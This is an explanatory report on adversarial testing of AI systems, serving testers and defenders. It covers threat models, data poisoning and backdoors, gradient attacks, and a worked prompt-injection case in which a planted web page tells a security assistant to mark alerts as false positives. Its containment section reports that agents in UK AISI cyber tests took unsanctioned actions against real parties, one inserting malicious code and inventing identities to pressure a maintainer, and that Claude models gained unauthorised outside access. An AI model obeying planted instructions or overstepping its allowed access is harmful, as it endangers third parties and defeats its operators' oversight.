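# Adversarial Testing of AI Systems: Attacked Inputs, Poisoned Data and Faulty Environments

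## What adversarial testing adds to functional tests and benchmarks

Adversarial testing is the search for conditions that make an AI system fail. A tester may alter the system's inputs, plant bad material in the data it learns from or reads, or break the tools and sensors it uses. The practice has roots in hardware engineering, where laboratories heat and shake devices until they fail, and in computer security, where companies pay specialists to break into their networks before criminals do. In machine learning, it grew after researchers found that changes too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier mislabel a photograph. Testers now also apply it to language models and to agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over several steps by calling tools or acting on their surroundings.

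Much of the testing of AI systems consists of functional tests, which check that a feature works, and benchmarks, which compare models. Adversarial tests usually take more effort than either and give results that are harder to interpret, so it helps to be exact about what they add.

### One assistant, three tests

The running example in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) is an AI assistant in a security operations centre, where staff monitor a company's networks for intrusions. The assistant summarises alerts, looks up published intelligence about attackers, recommends a severity level and can start a prepared response.

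A functional test checks that a system gives the specified result on chosen, legitimate inputs. For example, the tester writes an alert that company policy classes as high severity, gives it to the assistant, and checks that the assistant recommends "high" and sends the case to a human analyst. A pass means that the assistant handled this alert as specified. Anyone who relies on that result for other alerts assumes that those alerts resemble this one in the ways that matter.

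A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, and its score is the system's average performance on them. Suppose analysts have labelled a thousand past alerts and the assistant agrees with them on 950. If the company required 90%, the assistant passes, which shows that it does well on average on these alerts. It may do better or worse on new alerts of the same sort. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, measured on the questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the set is only a sample of that population. Both are averages, so a score of 95% doesn't show whether the 50 errors are scattered at random or all share a feature that an intruder can reproduce at will.

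An adversarial test is a search, within stated limits, for inputs, data or conditions that make a system fail. Here the tester hides instructions in a web page that the assistant will later retrieve, to try to get the assistant to obey them and downgrade a serious incident. If the first attempt fails, the tester changes the wording or the page and tries again until the budget runs out. In the scenario that Allahbakhsh and colleagues describe, the attacker keeps the incident from reaching a human without stealing a password or breaking into a server. A pass means only that this tester found no failure within these limits, and a weak enough search will pass any system. A failure is much firmer evidence, because one successful attack shows that the system can fail in that way.

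Testers need to be strict about what counts as a failure. Allahbakhsh and colleagues note that many model errors have nothing to do with an attacker. They count an error as a successful attack only if the attacker had a feasible way to cause it under an explicit threat model and the resulting behaviour defeated one of the system's purposes. A threat model states what the assumed attacker wants, what they know, what they can change and what resources they have.

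Organisations that write guidance on benchmarks mostly accept that benchmarks do not cover adversarial testing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective, and NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, puts adversarial probing outside the scope of its best-practice document.

### Why functional tests struggle with learned systems

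According to *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026), conventional software testing assumes that the same input gives the same output and that someone can say what the right output is, but neither assumption holds for machine learning.

The second assumption was already doubtful for ordinary programs. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) gives the example of a function that decides whether a year is a leap year, which a tester can check against the calendar because the right answers are known. For most programs, nobody has the answers in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of effort. Testers call this the oracle problem, where an oracle is whatever they use to judge whether an output is correct. They have several partial solutions. They can assert a condition that any correct output must meet, such as that a reported leap year is divisible by four.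 They can run two programs that ought to agree and investigate every disagreement. Or they can compare two related runs of one program, which is called metamorphic testing. For example, if the tester lists the same alerts in a different order, the assistant's severity ratings should not change.

The problem is worse for a learned component, because there is no complete statement of what it should do. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US body that advises government on science, observes that an ordinary component has a written functional specification, while a learned component has a set of training examples. No one can collect an example for every possible input, so the specification always has gaps. Engineers fill them by assuming smoothness, meaning that an input between two training examples should get a response between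 theirs. An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. It is often a case where the smoothness assumption fails, and two nearly identical images get different answers.

A model can also learn to rely on the wrong features of its training examples. The National Academies mention a classifier meant to distinguish bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. It would pass a functional test with a bear in the snow, and it might pass a benchmark whose photographs came from the same source as the training set. Formal proof offers only limited help, because the available methods cover narrow classes of change and do not scale to large networks, so verification has to rely on testing.

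The first assumption, that a repeated input gives a repeated output, often fails for language models. They normally choose each word partly at random, to a degree controlled by a setting called temperature. At temperature zero, the model should always take the most probable next word or word-piece. Even so, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that commercial services return different outputs for the same prompt at that setting. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces such differences to the number and version of the processors and to how many requests the machine handles together. These factors can affect rounding, and a tiny rounding difference early in a chain of reasoning can change the rest of it.

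Agents' results vary enough between runs to matter. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task of two agent benchmarks. They measured outcome consistency on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successful runs. The score is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.04 when it succeeds three times in five, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. A benchmark would report 50% both for an agent that always solves half its tasks and never solves the others, and for one that solves every task half the time, but their average consistency scores would be 1 and 0. Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on it. Passing a functional test once therefore does not show that such a system would pass it again.

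According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), the same request to an agent can also have several acceptable answers, and which ones are acceptable may depend on who is asking. A check has to accept those answers and still catch real errors, and nobody has a general method for writing such a check.

Adversarial testing avoids part of the oracle problem, which is the difficulty of knowing the right output for each test input. The tester starts with an input whose right answer is known and changes it in ways that should not change the answer. For example, a photograph of a stop sign still shows a stop sign after its pixels are slightly altered. This is metamorphic testing combined with a search for changes that make the system fail. It works only if the changes preserve the right answer, which is easy to ensure for pixels but can be a matter of judgement for text.

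### Average loss, largest loss and a changed model

An image classifier makes the difference easiest to write down, because a change to an image has a size. Let $f_\theta$ be a model with parameters $\theta$, the numbers it has learned. Let $L$ be its loss, a number that grows as the output gets more wrong. A benchmark takes $n$ inputs $x_i$ with right answers $y_i$ and computes the left-hand side of

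$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)\Big]$$

in order to estimate the right-hand side, the average loss over a fixed distribution $D$ of inputs. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, this is the error rate.

An attack on one input looks for something else:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)$$

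Here $\delta$ is the perturbation (the change made to the input), $\|\delta\|$ is its size, and $\epsilon$ is the largest size the tester allows. A common limit for images is 8/255, which means each colour value can change by at most 8 on its scale of 0 to 255.

Even within the permitted set of perturbations, a model's maximum loss can be far higher than its average loss. If one perturbation in a million fools the model, a tester who adds random noise will almost never find it. An attacker who can see inside the model and follow its gradient, the direction in which small changes raise the loss fastest, may find it in a few dozen steps. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a compromise in which the model must be right for most perturbations but may be wrong for a few. Its rationale is that training against the worst case tends to be overly conservative. That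 is a reasonable target for a system that faces only noise, but it offers little protection against an attacker who searches for the rare failures.

The figure that papers usually report is robust accuracy, the accuracy on the same inputs under a stated attack, as opposed to clean accuracy on unaltered inputs. It is easy to mistake for a worst case. In terms of loss it corresponds to

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

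which takes the worst perturbation of each input and then averages over the inputs. Adversarial training, the standard defence, adjusts $\theta$ to make this same quantity small. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, object that such an average gives no information about the inputs that are easiest to attack.

To find some, they took 1% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, choosing images that a reference model placed close to the border between two classes. They gave each image the wrong label that the reference model found most plausible, then trained a classifier with adversarial training. Where the classifier had learned the wrong label, they searched for a perturbation of at most 8/255 that would make it predict the true one. They succeeded on 91.10% of these images, while a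 conventional attack with the same limit succeeded on 36.82% of ordinary ones. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the attack on the mislabelled images pushed them back towards their true class, which is presumably easier. The model's overall robust accuracy hardly changed, so that number alone would not have revealed this fragile group.

Poisoning works on a different part of the formula. Training on a data set $S$ produces parameters

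$$\theta(S)=\arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S} L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)$$

An attacker who slips a small set $P$ of examples into the data gets $\theta(S\cup P)$, a different model. If the attacker cares about one target input $x_t$ with right answer $y_t$, and can plant at most $k$ examples, the attack is

$$\max_{|P|\le k} L\big(f_{\theta(S\cup P)}(x_t),y_t\big)$$

Evaluating even one candidate for $P$ exactly requires retraining the model, so this search takes far more computation than a search over inputs. The damage also lasts longer, because an altered image does harm only while the model is processing it, whereas a poisoned model stays poisoned even if every later input is clean. A benchmark may miss the poisoning, especially if the attacker has planted a backdoor, which is learned misbehaviour that appears only when a particular feature, the trigger, is present. The National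 Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), written for the US Air Force, acknowledges that tests on held-out data can catch a general loss of performance, and that testers cannot try every possible trigger.

"Poisoning" can also mean that an attacker plants text in documents that a finished system retrieves, as in the security assistant's case. In the notation above, retrieved text is part of the input $x$, and $\theta$ stays the same.

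### Operating margin

The operating margin is the distance between the conditions a system is meant to work in and those at which it fails. The idea is old in hardware. *A Statistical Perspective on Highly Accelerated Testing* (Thomas, 2015), a Sandia National Laboratories report, similarly defines margin as the level of stress a product can withstand compared with the level required of it. In highly accelerated life testing, engineers expose a device to rising temperature and vibration, separately and together, and to rapid swings between hot and cold, to find its operational limits and the causes of failure beyond them (National Research Council, *Reliability Growth*, 2015). If a device is specified to operate up to 40 °C and fails at 70 °C, its margin for heat is 30 degrees. A functional test at 40 °C doesn't measure this margin, because it would pass both this device and one that fails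 at 41 °C.

For a classifier, the natural counterpart of the failure temperature is the size of the smallest perturbation that produces a wrong answer. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, build a full curve from it. If $\delta^\star(x)$ is the smallest such perturbation for input $x$, then

$$\rho(\epsilon)=\text{the share of inputs with }\|\delta^\star(x)\|>\epsilon$$

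is the robust accuracy at limit $\epsilon$, and $\rho(0)$ is the clean accuracy. Take five images whose smallest fooling perturbations have sizes 0, 1, 2, 6 and 9, where 0 means that the model already gets the image wrong. Clean accuracy is 4/5. At a limit of 4, robust accuracy is 2/5.

Testers don't know these sizes for a large network. An attack finds a perturbation that works, but a smaller one may exist. If the attack on the third image finds a perturbation of size 5 but misses the one of size 2, measured robust accuracy at a limit of 4 rises to 3/5 even though the model is no better. Measured margins are therefore upper bounds on the true ones, and testers can't easily tell whether a good result comes from a strong defence or a weak attack.

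Reporting results at only one limit on the size of a change also hides how performance varies with that size. One model may hold up better against small changes and another against larger ones. When Scionis and colleagues moved the limit away from the value that a standard leaderboard uses, 17 defences on CIFAR-10 changed rank by five places or more under one measure of size.

Hardware engineers give two warnings about stress testing. First, it finds weaknesses but does not estimate how often a product will fail in ordinary use. The National Research Council rules out using it for such estimates because the tests are short and the stresses extreme. Second, a weakness found under extreme stress may not matter. Thomas retells the case of a television transformer that failed in a new way when an engineer put it through such a test. Hundreds of thousands were already in service. The manufacturer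 redesigned the transformer, but the redesign was unnecessary, because none of the old design ever failed that way in use.

### Where the hardware analogy weakens

The transformer's flaw was harmless because nobody was going to reproduce the laboratory's conditions in a living room to spoil a television set. An attacker, unlike heat, deliberately creates the conditions under which the system is weakest. A failure that would turn up once in a billion random inputs can turn up on every attempt once somebody knows the input. For hostile conditions, engineers therefore have to ask whether somebody with a given level of access could cause the stress, rather than whether it will occur in use.

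An attacker can also vary a model's input in far more directions than a hardware stress test covers. The National Research Council reports that highly accelerated life tests typically use two main stresses, temperature and vibration. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and an attacker can change each one separately. There are also several ways to measure the size of a change. The ℓ∞ measure takes the largest change to any one value, while ℓ1 adds up all the changes and so permits a large change concentrated in a few pixels. *Auto-ART* (2026) compares ten publicly listed robust models under several such measures. Average robustness across the measures was 12.3 percentage points lower than robustness under ℓ∞ alone, and robustness under each model's worst measure was 23.5 points lower. In the detailed profiles, models trained to resist ℓ∞ changes were consistently weakest against ℓ1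 attacks. A tester can therefore report a model's operating margin only for a stated kind of change, found by a stated search.

The analogy is even looser for text. Testers can count altered characters or words, but one planted sentence can reverse a document's effect on a language model, while a page of harmless rewording does nothing. Testers of language models often measure the attacker's effort instead, such as the number of attempts or the amount of content the attacker controls. These are useful measures of margin, but unlike degrees Celsius, they depend on who is attacking.

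### Kinds of attack, and faults without an attacker

The most widely used taxonomy of attacks is NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which sorts them partly by when they happen and partly by what the attacker wants. Evasion attacks alter the inputs to a trained model. Poisoning attacks interfere with training, through the data or the model's parameters. Privacy attacks extract information about the training data or the model. For generative systems, which produce text or images, the taxonomy adds misuse attacks, in which someone gets around the developer's safeguards to put the system to harmful use. For language models, it also separates direct prompting, where the attacker types to the model, from indirect prompt injection, where the attacker hides instructions in content that the model reads while working for someone else.

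In this report, adversarial testing covers attacks and faults that change what a system does. It excludes data theft, such as working out from a model's answers whether a particular patient's record was in its training set. It does include attacks that leak data by changing the system's behaviour, such as a planted instruction that makes an agent email a private file to a stranger.

Adversarial testing should also cover accidental faults, although much of the security literature sets them aside. Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures that arise without an adversary. The National Academies' Air Force report includes them. Its definition of "AI corruption" covers both deliberate and unintentional manipulation, and its list of possible causes includes heavy rain on a sensor and faulty hardware. Rabanser and colleagues study only accidental faults. They deliberately made tools fail with a probability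 of 0.2 and found that most models performed almost as well as under normal conditions. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning caused more trouble for many of the models.

A test bench can often use the same equipment to simulate accidental faults and attacks. An agent receives the same false number from a price feed whether a bug or a criminal produced it. But the test results have to be interpreted differently. Engineers can estimate the rate of an accidental fault from maintenance logs, then multiply it by the share of faults that the system fails to handle to get a failure rate. An attack has no such fixed rate, because the attacker can repeat it as often as access allows once it works, and change it if it stops working.

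## Set the failure criterion, the assumed attacker and the limits of the test

The outcome of an adversarial test depends heavily on the access the tester assumes the attacker has. The same security assistant may pass when the attacker can only send emails to the company but fail when the attacker can edit the documents it consults. Before running any attack, testers therefore write down what the system must achieve, who can influence it, which observable event counts as failure, and what the attacker wants, knows and has in resources. A tester who makes these choices after seeing the results can present almost any odd output as a finding or dismiss almost any finding.

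### The objective, the channels and the failure event

Allahbakhsh and colleagues begin with the operational objective, the outcome that a system must preserve even under attack. "The assistant should be safe" is too vague to check against a log. Their objective for the security assistant is that it must not downgrade or close a high-severity incident, or leave it out of escalation, without sufficient evidence and a human analyst's confirmation. An objective can also be a threshold, such as a minimum accuracy under attack. Testing a threshold requires estimating a rate, whereas one successful attack is enough to show that a system breaks a "never" rule.

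The tester then lists the channels through which other people can influence the system, and who controls each one. A member of the public may type prompts or upload files. A remote attacker can often choose text that ends up in logs, email headers or web pages. An insider may edit the knowledge base or label training examples, and a supplier may alter a data set or a plug-in. Someone near a camera can change what it records. If the tester leaves a channel off the list, a clean result gives no information about it.

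The failure event must be something a tester can observe, and it can be defined at several points between the model's output and the final harm. Suppose a tester attacks the security assistant 20 times. It recommends too low a severity in 8 runs, analysts notice the mistake in 6 of those, and the company wrongly closes the incident in the other 2. The attack success rate is 40% if a wrong recommendation counts as failure and 10% if only a wrongly closed incident does. The lower figure measures the whole procedure, so it depends on how alert the analysts were. If they later come to trust the assistant and check less, it will rise towards 40% even if the model stays the same.

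The choice of event also determines which attacks are relevant. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, discuss the field's best-known example, in which an attacker alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. If failure means that the classifier mislabels the sign, the attacker has to change the sign's appearance. If failure means that the car drives through a junction where it should have stopped, the attacker can also put a bag over the sign or knock it down. A car that copes with missing signs is protected against all of these attacks, while a more robust sign classifier protects only against changes to the sign's appearance.

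### The attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish attackers who want to make a system unavailable from those who want to make its outputs wrong. Within the second group, Gilmer and colleagues separate targeted attacks, which need one specific error, from untargeted attacks, for which any error will do. The difference matters for the security assistant because an intruder wants a "high" rating to become "low". A tester who counts every changed rating as a success would include runs where "high" became "critical", the opposite of what the intruder wants.

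The attacker's assumed knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker has the model's internals and training data, to black-box, where the attacker can only submit inputs and see the answers. A black-box attacker may also have a limited number of queries. Black-box results from the laboratory don't always carry over to deployed services. Studies had reported fooling image classifiers more than 95% of the time with fewer than 1,000 queries, but *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* tried such attacks on commercial cloud services and found them less effective. The paper attributes the difference to several common mistakes in the earlier experiments.

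Access covers what the attacker can change. For attacks on a model's inputs, Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five cases, which the table lists with their examples.

| What the attacker can submit | Example |
|---|---|
| An input they were handed, with changes that no person can detect | None found |
| An input they were handed, with any changes that preserve its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped or filmed from a television screen |
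| Any input that looks genuine to a person | A disguise that gets a banned visitor past face-recognition cameras while guards watch |
| Any input that carries the required content | Spam that still advertises, or malware that still runs |
| Any input at all | Whatever unlocks a stolen phone's face scanner |

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would need to make undetectable changes and found no compelling example. Most of the defence papers they surveyed still tested small changes to a given image. Small changes are convenient for testers because they leave the right answer intact, but someone uploading a pirated film has no reason to keep changes small. A piracy filter that withstands changes of 8/255 to each colour value may still miss a film with a wide border around it.

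A budget can limit queries, computing time, money or the amount of planted text. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) varied the number of candidate changes its attack tried at each step. The attack uses the gradient to pick out promising changes to a file, tries a number of them and keeps the best. Trying more candidates per step raised the success rate, but with diminishing returns. If the success rate is still climbing when a test's budget runs out, an attacker with twice the budget would probably do noticeably better.

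Finally, the tester has to state whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If the attacker must commit to a method before the defender builds the model, the defender can collect examples of the attack and train on them. If the defender moves first, the model must withstand any attack designed afterwards, including an adaptive attack aimed at that particular defence. Gilmer and colleagues think that papers that left this unstated contributed to a cycle of researchers proposing defences that others soon broke.

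### The security assistant's test case

Allahbakhsh and colleagues work through these decisions for their security assistant. It rates alerts, drafts notes for analysts and can update tickets, the records that staff keep of each incident. Humans must approve destructive actions, but the assistant influences what they look at by ranking incidents, suppressing duplicates and recommending closure. Its trusted inputs are the company's detection rules and policies, its approved response plans and commands from logged-in analysts. Raw logs, ticket comments, email headers and outside web pages are untrusted or only partly trusted.

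The assumed attacker is an outsider who has no account on the platform and can't see the assistant's standing instructions or alter the model or the response plans. But the attacker can choose text that the assistant will read, such as a file name, a command typed on a compromised machine or a page on a domain they own. This assumption is modest because security tools routinely collect text that intruders wrote. The attacker wants to stop a serious incident from reaching a human, or at least to delay it.

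In one version of the attack, the intruder registers a domain with a page that looks like a software-update notice but includes an instruction for automated systems to treat related alerts as false positives. The assistant looks up the domain while investigating the alert and reads the page. If it follows the instruction rather than treating it as evidence about the intruder, it may downgrade the incident.

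The test counts any of these events as a failure:

- The assistant rates a high-severity incident below the level that triggers escalation.
- Its summary for the analyst omits relevant signs of an intrusion.
- It recommends closing the incident despite evidence of an intrusion.
- It starts or recommends a response without escalation when the policy requires escalation.
- It presents the planted text as authoritative evidence for a lower severity.

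The tester holds the alert, the escalation policy, the documents the assistant can retrieve and the assistant's configuration constant. The tester first runs the alert without the planted text to confirm that the assistant rates the incident as high severity and recommends escalation. The tester then adds the text through one of the outsider's channels and runs the same alert many times, because the model's outputs vary. For each trial, the tester records the versions of the model and its instructions, the temperature setting, the documents retrieved, the tools available, every tool call, the recommended severity and the final state of the ticket.

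Allahbakhsh and colleagues describe comparing repeated attacked runs with a single clean run, but one clean run is too few. An assistant that mishandles one in five such alerts without any attack has an 80% chance of passing it. The tester would then blame the planted text for errors the assistant makes anyway. The clean condition needs about as many runs as the attacked one.

The tester counts an error as penetration, the term security testers use for a successful attack, only if it has a feasible attack path and violates an objective. If the assistant also underrates the incident in the clean runs, that is a quality problem for the people who maintain the model. If the planted text changes the assistant's behaviour without violating the objective, Allahbakhsh and colleagues call the result behavioural susceptibility. If the attack succeeds only under a particular configuration, such as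 when the assistant can close tickets by itself, they call it conditional penetration. A downgrade that the tester achieved by editing the model's parameters would not count here, because the assumed attacker is an outsider who can't edit them. It would count if the assumed attacker had broken into the place where the company stores its models.

The rule is good because without it a tester could report every mistake a language model makes as a security finding. But the last of the five failure events fits it badly. The assistant might cite the planted text as a reason for a lower severity and still send the incident to an analyst rated "high". This counts as susceptibility under the rule but as penetration under the list. Testers should decide how to classify such cases before the first run, since the attack success rate may depend on them. The rule also needs changing for accidental faults,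 because a broken data feed that causes the same downgrade does the company the same harm. For faults, the test should require a cause that could plausibly occur in service instead of a feasible attack.

Allahbakhsh and colleagues offer the case as an illustration and report no success rates. The case is useful because it replaces "the model was fooled" with a claim others can check about a particular attacker, channel and consequence.

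### How strong an attacker to assume

Researchers disagree about how much knowledge and computing power to give the attacker. Some follow cryptography, where designers have long assumed that the enemy knows everything about a cipher except the key, a principle that Auguste Kerckhoffs published in 1883. For an AI system, this means giving the attacker the model's parameters, the details of any defence and ample computing power. The main argument for doing so, which Gilmer and colleagues mention in passing, is that a stronger attacker can always imitate a weaker one. Let $A$ be the set of attacks open to an attacker and $s(a)$ the success rate of attack $a$. Then

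$$\max_{a\in A_{\text{weak}}} s(a)\;\le\;\max_{a\in A_{\text{strong}}} s(a)\quad\text{whenever}\quad A_{\text{weak}}\subseteq A_{\text{strong}}$$

If even the best attack by the strong attacker rarely succeeds, the defender needn't worry about weaker attackers or about the model's details leaking later. But if an attacker with full knowledge succeeds, an outsider may still fail.

The inequality holds for the best possible attacks, which testers may not have found. Gilmer and colleagues noticed papers that reported more robustness against white-box attackers than against black-box ones, which is impossible if both attacks are the best possible. They call this hardness inversion and treat it as a sign that the stronger attacker's search got stuck. Testers can easily check for it whenever a test includes more than one kind of attacker.

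The comparison with cryptography is imperfect because a good cipher survives an enemy who knows its design, whereas many models fail against an attacker with full knowledge. If every candidate model fails, the test doesn't help anyone choose between them unless the tester also measures how large a change or how much effort each failure took. Gilmer and colleagues therefore want threat models in which neither the attacker nor the defender always wins.

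In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that actual attackers use simple tactics against systems that rely on machine learning, and that security staff have therefore given defences against sophisticated attacks a low priority. They call for precise threat models that account for the attacker's costs. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examined published examples of supposedly real-world attacks, mostly from a catalogue kept by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. It found that some would not have served a real attacker's goals. In others, academics had attacked a working system without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to attack it.

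The case is especially strong for network intrusion detectors, which look for signs of attack in a company's traffic. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that an outsider can't see such a detector's gradients and normally can't query it. The features the detector measures also depend on one another, so an attacker can't adjust them freely. The paper considers simple changes made without any knowledge of the model to be the most practical attacks, and concludes that most defences against gradient-based attacks are burdensome and achieve little in this setting.

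*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* replies that an attacker without gradients could try random changes, keep the best and continue from there. The paper assumes that the rest of the attack would work much as it does with gradients. On this view, gradients let a tester find quickly what a patient attacker would find more slowly. This is persuasive for a malware detector that an attacker can install and query repeatedly, but much less so for an intrusion detector whose output the attacker never sees. The record of past attacks may also be a poor guide, because an intruder who evades a detector leaves no alert and because AI agents that write and run code will probably make elaborate attacks easier than they were in 2022.

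Much of the disagreement disappears once the tester says what the result is for. A test with a full-knowledge attacker estimates what any attacker could achieve. Developers need this estimate when they compare defences or publish a model's parameters. Full knowledge is realistic in the second case because anyone can download the model. A test with a cost-limited attacker estimates what the expected attackers will achieve, which a company needs to know when deciding where to spend its security budget. These results go out of date sooner because attackers' costs and habits change.

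For the security assistant, a sensible tester would do both. The tester would first use white-box access to a copy of the model to find text that works, then plant that text on an ordinary web page, with no other access, to see whether the outsider could have used it. If the text works there, the attack is realistic, though the outsider would still have had to find the text without the tester's help.

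### Containing the test

An adversarial test is meant to make an agent misbehave, so the tester has to make sure the misbehaviour can't hurt anyone. For the security assistant, that means testing an isolated copy that handles invented alerts and uses dummy accounts with no power over real systems. Outgoing email goes to a server that stores messages without delivering them. The planted web page belongs on a server inside the test network, because other people's AI systems might read it on the public web. Network rules block the assistant from all but a short list of addresses. Allahbakhsh and colleagues add that the written permission for a test should specify which behaviours testers may provoke, including whether they may create false tickets or trigger tool calls.

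A test also needs stop rules. One kind ends the search when the budget runs out, and another halts the whole test immediately if, for example, the agent contacts an unlisted address or uses a real password. In *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate advises testers to rehearse emergency shutdowns, give agents few permissions and use short-lived credentials that operators can quickly revoke. It also warns against relying only on prompts or the model's own safeguards.

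In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, learned how much these precautions matter. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which its staff tested how well seven models could carry out cyberattacks on simulated computer networks. Staff had left the internet open so that the agents could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that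 Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs.

AISI had given the agents the internet access they used, so they had not broken out of their test environment. AISI's mistake was to rely on them not to misuse that access. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone, and an error in the task prompt led some to believe that they could not solve the challenge within its intended scope. The actions began on 25 July, but nobody noticed until the 28th, when general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. Staff then ended all the runs within an hour.

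AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) explains that by 1 October AISI had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and revised the design of its tests, and could resume most of the paused tests. In the incident report, AISI also promises to check that each task can be solved by the intended route. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) states the principle that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

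Testers also need to check that the network is actually closed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cyber tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the environment and left it connected. Anthropic's first search of its records missed one of the four cases, and it later scanned about 481 million transcripts to look for others. Trying to reach an outside address from the test machine before the first run takes far less work than searching the records afterwards.

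Containment can also change the result. An agent that can't download a tool may fail at an attack it could carry out on the open internet, and the tester may overestimate the system's safety margin. Testers can make the test more realistic by copying the tools an attacker would use into the closed network. They should report what remained blocked, because those limits are also part of the threat model.

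## Search for small input changes that cause errors

Researchers used image classifiers to develop most methods for measuring an AI system's operating margin, because these classifiers are the easiest systems to attack in a controlled way. The tester knows what each photograph shows, can measure any change to it, and can run millions of trials on one computer without endangering anybody.

### The first adversarial examples

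Two groups reported in 2013 that small changes to an input can cause a classifier to make errors. Battista Biggio and colleagues, in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, attacked classifiers for handwritten digits and detectors of malicious PDF files. They worked out which change to an input would lower the classifier's score fastest, took a small step in that direction, and repeated the process. They only added material to the PDF files, because deleting any might have broken the malware.

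Christian Szegedy and colleagues, in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, looked for the smallest change that would make a deep network give a chosen wrong answer $t$. In the notation used so far, with colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, they approximately solved

$$\min_{\delta}\; c\,\|\delta\| + L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),t\big)\quad\text{with } x+\delta\in[0,1]^n$$

where $c$ sets how much weight the search gives to keeping the change small. They succeeded on every image they tried, usually with changes that a person would struggle to see. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some that had learned from different photographs. This property, called transfer, makes it hard to blame the errors on the quirks of one training run. It also gives an attacker a way to fool a model they can't inspect.

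### Gradient attacks, from one step to many

The search that Szegedy and colleagues used was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy replaced it with a single step in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, which they posted in 2014. Their fast gradient sign method computes

$$x' = x+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x),y)\big)$$

The tester runs the image through the model and calculates the loss for the right answer $y$. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows how much raising each colour value would raise or lower the loss. The method uses only the gradient's sign, and moves every value by the full permitted amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. The tester then clips any value outside the valid colour range. In the paper's best-known example, a network classed a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence. After a change of less than 2 levels out of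 255 in each colour value, the network classed it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

A single step works well only if the gradient at the starting image still points the right way at the end of the step. In a deep network, it often doesn't. Projected gradient descent, which Madry and colleagues made the standard attack in 2018, takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each:

$$x^{(t+1)}=\Pi_{S}\Big(x^{(t)}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^{(t)}),y)\big)\Big)$$

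Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $S$ is the set of permitted images, and $\Pi_S$ moves an image that has left this set back to the nearest point inside it. Suppose a colour value starts at 100, can change by at most 8 levels and moves 2 levels per step. If the gradient stays positive, the value goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The fifth step would take it to 110, so the projection returns it to 108. If the gradient changes sign on the way, the value moves back down, which the one-step method can't do.

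In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) generate attacked images for training using ten steps of 2/255 with a limit of 8/255. To measure robustness, testers usually take more steps and restart the search from several random points in the permitted set, because a search can get stuck where no small step raises the loss. They count an image as robust only if every restart fails.

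### Why random noise misses the failure

A linear classifier shows why a tester needs the gradient at all. Suppose it takes the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image and computes a score

$$s(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{3072} w_i x_i+b$$

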